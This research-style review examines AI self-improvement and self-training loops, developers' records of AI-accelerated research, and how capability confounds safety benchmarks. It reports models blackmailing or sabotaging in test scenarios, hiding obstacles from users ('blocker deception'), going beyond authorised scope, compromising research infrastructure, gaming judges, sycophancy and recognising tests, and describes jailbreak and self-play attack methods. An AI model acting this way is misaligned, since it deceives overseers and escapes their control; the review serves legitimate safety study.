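Reasoning during the test also mattered. With it switched off, the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Agentic Misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. That is still less than half the original model's 84.0% without reasoning, so part of the improvement does not depend on reasoning during the test.

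### Whether the gains would compound

SIGMA makes only one pass. Nobody has shown that the improved model would write better dilemmas or grade more wisely, as bootstrapping would require. People wrote the Spec, the fields and the list of threats, so the model never had to work out what good conduct is or where it might be at risk.

A second pass would face the same obstacle as self-play on code, where the solver learns nothing from tasks it always completes. SIGMA accepts a pair only if the model fails on at least one of the two dilemmas. If the model handles each dilemma correctly with probability s, independently of the other, the chance that a new pair is hard enough is 1 − s². That is 75% when s is 0.5, 19% when s is 0.9 and 2% when s is 0.99. To keep learning, the model would have to write harder dilemmas as it improved, and still recognise the right answers to those it gets wrong.

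More data from the same scenarios did not steadily improve results. With one attempt at a dilemma pair per scenario, fine-tuning lowered the Agentic Misalignment score to 9.8%. Two attempts gave 1.1%, four gave 3.3% and eight gave 3.8%. These scores are so close to zero that a second round could hardly show a gain. A fair test of whether gains compound would need harder scenarios and two versions of the second round, one in which the improved model writes and grades the dilemmas and one in which the original model does.

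Other projects do repeat the process, with more outside help. *STaR*, the early reasoning loop, kept only the attempts that reached a known answer. *STAR-S* (2026) does something similar for safety over three rounds. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and the program discards answers that help with harmful prompts or refuse harmless ones. The label takes the place of the known answer, so this works only where a simple label is enough to determine what the model should do.

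*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a longer cycle. In each round, automated attackers look for requests that get past the model's refusals, and an automated search tries different ways of training on the failures. The best new model replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. Across four models, the success rate of a multi-turn attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31%.

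*ReSI* sets its limits on lost skill relative to the original model, not the previous round's model, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. But the 31% is the result after all the rounds, and attributing it to the repetition would require a comparison with a single round that used the same total amount of attack data and training.

### Claude rewriting its own advice

Anthropic has used a related method on the models it sells. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first had Claude write thousands of similar situations and trained it on transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

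They then added an instruction to consider ethics while Claude wrote the answers, and removed the instruction before training. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The model had made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but the second set also contained good reasons for it.

Another dataset worked as well with far less text. It consists of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical problem. Claude drafts and improves the problem, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant section of its constitution. Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 1% of the time after training on this data, and 19% of the time after training on data made without the final rewrite. This rewrite closely resembles the revision step in Constitutional AI, but that step had much less effect in Zhang's comparison. The model, the prompts and the tests all differed, so the two results don't show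 when rewriting works.

For self-training, the most important comparison is how the models behaved outside the tempting situations. Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on Kutasov and colleagues' separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on those audits, even though giving advice is much less like the test. If the researchers had looked only at the test, they would have thought the narrow training had succeeded.

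This is still a single pass, and the researchers chose the kinds of problem and the guidance for revising them. The paper doesn't address whether a model trained this way would give its successor better advice.

### When the model's own behaviour sets the standard

A loop can also do without a document and use the model's better behaviour as the standard for its worse behaviour. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start from the fact that a model may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question alone. The student sees the question with the user's suggestion and writes an answer. Training then reduces, for each word the student writes,

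log p(word | question with suggestion) − log p₀(word | question alone)

where p is the student's probability and p₀ is the teacher's. Suppose a user has suggested option C, the student gives C a probability of 40%, and the teacher, which has not seen the suggestion, gives it 5%. The difference is log 8, about 2.1, so training makes C less likely.

Across three models, training the student on its own answers reduced the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%. An offline version, in which the student copied answers the teacher had written beforehand, reduced it to 11.2%. The offline version also reduced capability much more in one model, gpt-oss-20b, which lost 15 to 35 points on three capability tests, compared with about 7 points or less when it trained on its own answers.

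The same method made the models resist jailbreaks. A separate attacker, trained afresh against each model, succeeded about 97% of the time before the training and about 1% of the time after it. (The paper gives conflicting figures for the offline version under this attack, so the size of the advantage is unclear.)

The teacher never changes, which rules out the feedback that destroyed refusals in repeated self-distillation. A fixed teacher also limits the gain, because the student can learn to behave well in more situations but no better than the original model already did on an easier prompt. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if no prompt brings out the right behaviour.

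Consistency is a poor standard if the model's settled habits are bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute gave models specific faults and then applied seven other methods that train a model to agree with itself, including self-grading and self-revision. The training usually weakened reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse. They suggest that training a model to agree with itself weakens intermittent faults but reinforces stable ones.

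### When users or opponents set the standard

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used users' replies as the standard for a model's answers. For example, a user who asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence may complain in the next message. The method shows the model that complaint, recalculates how likely the model finds each word of its earlier answer, and trains the model to avoid the words that have become less likely.

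The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers, Qwen3 8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy in following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller Qwen model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. The other two, both Olmo models, barely changed.

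The paper calls this an improvement in alignment, but these tests measure what a judge prefers and whether the model follows instructions. They contain no harmful requests, and an experiment on personal preferences shows why that matters. A model learned a simulated user's taste for short, casual answers within about 50 exchanges, and when the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. That is useful for style, but the model would adapt in the same way to a user who preferred flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar set-up with a simulated user who praised the model's initial refusals, and those refusals still weakened.

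Self-play for safety uses an outside classifier as its standard. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewords a request to try to get an unsafe answer, and the defender responds. Some requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, so it can't win by refusing everything.

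The paper proves a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, assuming that a plain refusal always scores zero. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender must average at least zero, since it could always refuse. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it and push the average below zero. So every response must score at least zero, which the classifier counts as safe. Real training does not reach this equilibrium, and even at equilibrium the defender can cause any kind of harm that the classifier misses.

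In practice, training both roles together produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, whose attacks converged on a few themes. It also reduced successful attacks on already safety-trained models by up to 95%. Rewarding only the game could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers also trained it on its own earlier answers. Unlike SIGMA's single pass, the attacker here keeps raising the difficulty, but only within one norm, refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, which an outside classifier can already score.

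### An outside anchor, or a better sense of what judges want

SIGMA's gains have two possible explanations. The written norms may give training a fixed reference outside the model, so that the model learns to apply them in new situations. Or the model may only have become better at recognising what a judge will score highly. Both explanations predict the same scores on tests that resemble the training, so only tests that differ from it can distinguish them.

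Models trained on their own judgments can learn to please the judge, because self-judging can reward persuasive errors. Rubrics do not remove this problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific rubrics learned to satisfy the training judge, but a stronger judge did not rate their answers as better. Hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step made the rubrics harder to exploit.

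SIGMA's tests used different judges from the one in training, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is some evidence that the model didn't merely learn Qwen's quirks, but it is limited because Zhou's persuasive errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training. AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment provide stronger evidence because they test what the model does with its tools, and a good explanation doesn't make an action like blackmail acceptable.

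How far these tests are from the training is debatable. Their form is new, because SIGMA trained only on single questions about what the model would do, but their subject is familiar. The list of threats includes a model that protects its own goals or avoids oversight, and the Spec includes an instruction not to resist being shut down or retrained. That is close to the situation in Agentic Misalignment. Given the result in *Teaching Claude Why*, it would be useful to see broad audits on subjects that neither the Spec nor the list of threats covers.

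The best evidence for an anchor comes from experiments that change the document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about a Model Spec before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the earlier texts described. A general sense of what judges like would not produce that difference. SIGMA's variants also support an anchor, since removing the helpfulness principles made the model more cautious.

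But a model can know a document without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Still, models that knew the constitution better blackmailed less, so the knowledge did affect their behavior.

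Researchers cannot tell which reading is right while models may recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it expects a judge would pass every test in SIGMA, and Zhang and colleagues leave this question to future work. Researchers could compare how the model behaves in scenarios it rates as probable tests with how it behaves in scenarios it takes to be real. If the norms are an anchor, it should behave about the same in both.

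A developer who alternated rounds of training on norms with rounds on mathematics and code would need to know whether the gains from the norms training last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but the later training itself targeted harmlessness. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which had AI agents design the alignment training, did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

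## What AI developers' own records show

Leading developers already run a much larger loop, in which each model helps their staff build the next one. People use the models this loop produces, so the developers' records give direct evidence about real products, which a test on a small model can't. But the records are harder to interpret, because the developers decide what to measure and publish.

### How much of the work models do

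By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

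In research, Claude does best when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

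Choosing what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step at each one. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

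A Claude judge also decides whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Some of that rise could come from a judge that accepts weak evidence of success, as in Zhou's audit.

OpenAI published similar records in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

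In November OpenAI published a follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents finish a task unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

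### How much faster progress has become

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers.

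The main remaining public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the 1.9, or a little under two-fifths of Anthropic's current rate of progress.

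Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. If AI has doubled the speed of capability work, the public needs to know how much effort goes into alignment to judge whether it is keeping pace, but has no audited figure.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe,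 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better algorithms. Suppose growth in computing power supplied between a third and a half of past progress and has not accelerated. Algorithms must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

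algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which needs 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises the labour estimate to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

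The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the square is an assumption and people judge their own productivity badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up "very unlikely". Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold rise in code that researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

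Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop is strong. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that models can become central to building AI without setting off a runaway process, because friction offsets much of the gain. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows one way this could happen. If models do four-fifths of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 3.6 times faster. Anthropic already has this problem because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

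*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One year of doubled progress doesn't settle the dispute, because it is too short to show whether each gain makes the next one easier, as a strong loop requires.

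### How this loop differs from self-training

In the training experiments, a model's own answers became its training data, so any habit in those answers could pass directly into the next round. In the developers' loop, the model mostly writes code and runs experiments, while people choose the goals and decide what the next model learns from. A model that flatters its users may still write a good program for loading data, and that program doesn't pass the flattery on to the next model.

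A model can still pass on its habits when it writes training examples or grades answers. For example, Claude wrote much of the data in *Teaching Claude Why*. But developers also repeat alignment training for every new model, which pushes it back towards their norms, whereas a loop that trains only on mathematics has no comparable step.

The two kinds of loop share a weakness because models progress fastest on work that a program can score. This includes some alignment research. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the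 problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Faster research of this kind helps alignment to the extent that the score measures what matters.

People see less of the work as they hand more of it to AI models. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company warns that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound" as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It presents this as one possible future and doesn't claim to have observed it.

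### Successive models compared

OpenAI's releases provide the clearest comparison because the company ran some of the same tests on consecutive models. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the new models' gains in capability.

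| Models | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target (lower is better) | 48% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | Up 5.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | Up 9 points |
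| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Most alignment tests | About the same |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Failing to mention obstacles (two tests) | More often |

From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, capability and alignment both improved on these tests. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, capability rose again while alignment stayed roughly level, with one clear improvement and one clear decline. The two steps gave different results, and two are too few to establish a trend.

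The fall from 48% to 0% came on a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI designed the test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a site where developers share AI models. The company had discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks. It therefore had a strong reason to work on this fault before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The result shows that OpenAI could fix a known problem in the setting it tested, but it is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has noticed yet.

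The decline in GPT-6.2 is worrying for a loop in which models do research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the term "blocker deception" for the behavior tested, in which something such as a missing file blocks part of the work and the model doesn't mention it. If an agent did this while running an experiment, a researcher might trust a result that the agent never properly obtained, and build the next model on it. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make such omissions much less common. These instructions protect people who use Codex, but the tendency remains in the model's weights.

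OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026), so researchers are likely to rely on it. The "about the same" result on alignment tests may make the model look more aligned than it is, because its system card reports more signs that it knew when it was being tested (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

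Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tracks capability across many Claude models but does not track alignment in the same way. Readers can see how much faster Claude has become at optimising code, but not whether it has become more honest about its work over the same period.

### What the companies and their staff say

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained on close copies of a test, which improved the test score and little else. If this is common, greater capability could expose the weakness even if alignment training gets no worse, because a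 more capable model can act in more situations that the training didn't cover.

Released models may also make alignment look better than it is. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

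The opinions of unnamed staff are weaker evidence than test scores, and people inside a company can be wrong about its models. But the report points to a bias in the public record. If a company holds back its worst-behaved models, comparing released models will understate any gap between capability and alignment. The held-back models still matter because the company can use them internally for research.

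OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume" that alignment will keep pace with capability. Its chief scientist argued the same day that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Slowing work on one model does not necessarily slow the research overall. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

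### Why the records cannot show the cause

Neither company builds a second version of each model without AI assistance for comparison. The published scores would look the same whether GPT-6.2 fails to mention obstacles more often because of something earlier models contributed to its training, because people chose different data, or because they rewarded finished work too heavily.

Repeated alignment training makes the problem worse because it can hide a fault passed down from an earlier model. If each new model started out slightly less inclined to follow its developers' norms, and the developers trained each one a little harder to make up for this, the released models would still score about the same. To detect this, a company could run the same alignment tests on every model before and after alignment training, and publish how much training it took to close the gap.

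The companies also choose which tests to publish. They have good reasons to replace old tests, since new models can master them and new incidents reveal new faults. But a test introduced with one model can't show a long-term trend unless the company also runs it on older models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer could run a controlled experiment with two small models, giving both the same computing power and alignment training but using a recipe designed by AI agents for one and by people for the other. If the model with the AI-designed recipe were more capable but followed the norms less closely, and this happened again over several generations, it would be evidence that AI assistance caused the difference.

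## Which measurements mix capability with alignment

Self-improvement loops are meant to raise skill, and skill affects most of the scores that researchers use to measure alignment. A better alignment score after training may mean only that the model has become more competent, and a worse one may mean that it now succeeds at harmful tasks it used to fail. Capability scores are also flawed, and some show gains even when nobody has trained the model.

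### What else changes each score

A model can raise its win rate through greater skill, longer answers or tidier presentation, so Llama 2's doubled win rate in the self-rewarding experiment was hard to interpret. Correcting for length doesn't remove the effects of skill and presentation. Scores for following exact instructions have a similar problem, since a model that misses a 50-word limit may simply have miscounted.

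A model's refusal rate on harmful requests can rise because it refuses requests of every kind, and it can fall without the model becoming less cautious. For example, a weak model may fail to understand an encoded harmful request and reply that it can't help, which counts as a refusal. If it later learns to decode the request, it may comply, but it was always willing to help with the same request in plain words.

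Tests that ask a model to spot danger can also reward indiscriminate caution. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right in 52.7% of its warnings, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 models they scored, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

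Refusing harmful requests may not be a single trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful prompts on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. In three sets, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little room to measure improvement. In the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. The researchers also predicted which of 81 models would pass which HarmBench items. Their predictions were clearly better when they gave each model separate refusal levels for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text, instead of a single level. A quarter of the HarmBench items concern copyright, so a model's score could stay the same if it began refusing to recite song lyrics but also began helping with chemical weapons.

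AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1. That score could reflect more refusals or more failed attempts. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on graduate-level science questions and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

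Truthfulness tests depend on knowledge. A model that knows the right answer can more easily avoid a popular wrong one, as TruthfulQA requires, even if it is no readier to admit ignorance. The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, has the same weakness. It is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

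Brier score = calibration error + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. After more training, it says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is still zero, so the improvement in its Brier score to 0.09 reflects only what it learned.

### Safety scores that follow capability

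Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common such overlap is. (The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.) They took 26 chat models and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one, using the weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The combined score captured about 71% of it.
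3. Rank the models by this capability score and by each safety score, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
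| MT-Bench (a judge's ratings of conversations) | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes between answers) | 62.1% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventure games) | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. Most of these measure a model's knowledge or the quality of its answers, while tests of a model's tendencies mostly had low or negative correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues noticed this pattern in the ethics tests but warned against relying on it without measuring each test's correlation. A strong negative correlation can also mislead. The weapons test counts knowledge as a danger, so a model that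 learns biology gets a worse score even if it would never share what it knows.

These correlations are across different models, whereas a self-training loop changes one model. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so the two scores can rise together even if neither affects the other. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test measures norms well.

Later studies found a less regular pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to act unsafely, found only a weak link with general capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. It had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though chance could explain the change.

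Correlations from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding by Gringras that results on one safety benchmark barely predict results on another. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction from the *Safetywashing* table to a self-training loop.

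### Correcting for skill

A safety score can rise while a model's conduct stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions before and after a round of self-training. Both times, when it doesn't know an answer, it says so 40% of the time and otherwise makes one up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 50 | 80 |
| Questions it cannot answer | 50 | 20 |
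| Says that it doesn't know | 20 | 8 |
| Makes something up | 30 | 12 |
| Truthfulness score (no false statement) | 70% | 88% |
| Admits ignorance when it doesn't know | 40% | 40% |

The truthfulness score rises by 18 points because the model has learned more facts. The last row corrects for this by counting only the questions that the model can't answer. A researcher can find these by asking the model every question many times in a separate test that requires a guess, then checking the guesses against an answer key. The 20 questions that the model still can't answer after training are probably the hardest, so the fairest comparison uses those 20 in both rounds.

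Harmful tasks need a different correction. Suppose an agent attempts 30% of harmful tasks both before and after training, but the share of attempts that succeed rises from 40% to 80%. It then completes 24% of harmful tasks instead of 12%. If it also completes 40% and then 80% of harmless tasks that need the same steps, dividing gives

attempts before = 12% / 40% = 30%, and attempts after = 24% / 80% = 30%

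The agent's willingness hasn't changed, but the harm has doubled, so a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs the uncorrected figure. The division assumes that harmful and harmless tasks are equally hard and that the agent attempts every harmless one. Applied roughly to SIGMA's AgentHarm scores, it gives a figure that falls from about 30% to 19%, so lost skill does not explain that improvement.

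With many models, researchers can make a statistical correction instead. Wang and colleagues predicted each model's safety rank from its capability rank, then compared how far the actual ranks differed from the predictions. After this correction, AgentHarm safety still correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test, so AgentHarm probably measures more than incompetence. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. But the correction used knowledge tests to measure capability, and AgentHarm also depends on skill with tools. Matched harmless tasks measure that skill directly, and they work even with only two versions of one model.

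### Errors in measuring capability

Accuracy can rise while a model gets worse in other ways. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three open models on their own answers for up to five rounds, using a program to check the answers against an answer key. In one run, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics rose by 11 percentage points to 73%.

Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model from the first round could already solve nearly all the problems that Mistral had newly learned to solve. The later rounds had mainly made it more likely to give a right answer on the first try. That is a useful gain, but it is narrower than learning to solve new kinds of problem. Mistral's answers also became less varied with each round.

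After supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model did worse on unfamiliar problems from a separate algebra test. After preference training it did better overall, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model improved at easy problems at the expense of hard ones. However, they measure the gap as a fraction of the score on the easiest level, so it can widen even when both scores rise. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap would grow from 75% to 76%.

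Some apparent gains and losses come from the test itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on its own answers for three rounds and ran the same tests on an untrained copy. They first gave the untrained copy 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one answer per problem each time. Between the two runs, it seemed to have forgotten nine problems and learned six. They had switched off random sampling, but the server processed many requests together, which can slightly alter a model's output. In a further check, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

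Another common test counts problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained copy failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them, once each. Without this control, a researcher could conclude that training had enabled the model to solve 28% of the problems it had previously failed. If a model solves a problem on average once in 200 attempts, it has a 53% chance of never solving it in one set of 128 attempts and a 47% chance of solving it at least once in the next.

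The same study almost produced a false finding about safety. With ten prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points during self-training. The researchers then used 50 prompts and ran the test three times on the same saved models. For one training method, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points across the three runs. Only the second change was statistically significant, and the other runs did not reproduce it. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, roughly the smallest change that 50 prompts can reliably detect. That limit shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a change of 3 points would take about 670 prompts. Repeating the same prompts helps much less than adding new ones.

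A rising average can hide a substantial loss of skill. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, training with the STaR method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. The model learned to solve 149 problems but could no longer reliably solve 106 others. The untrained copy typically appeared to lose about eight, which helped to confirm that the trained model's loss was real.

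### Distance from the starting model

*SAHOO* proposes a Goal Drift Index, which treats distance from the starting model's answers as a sign of misalignment:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.12 × change in vocabulary + 0.21 × change in format + 0.29 × shift in the range of answers

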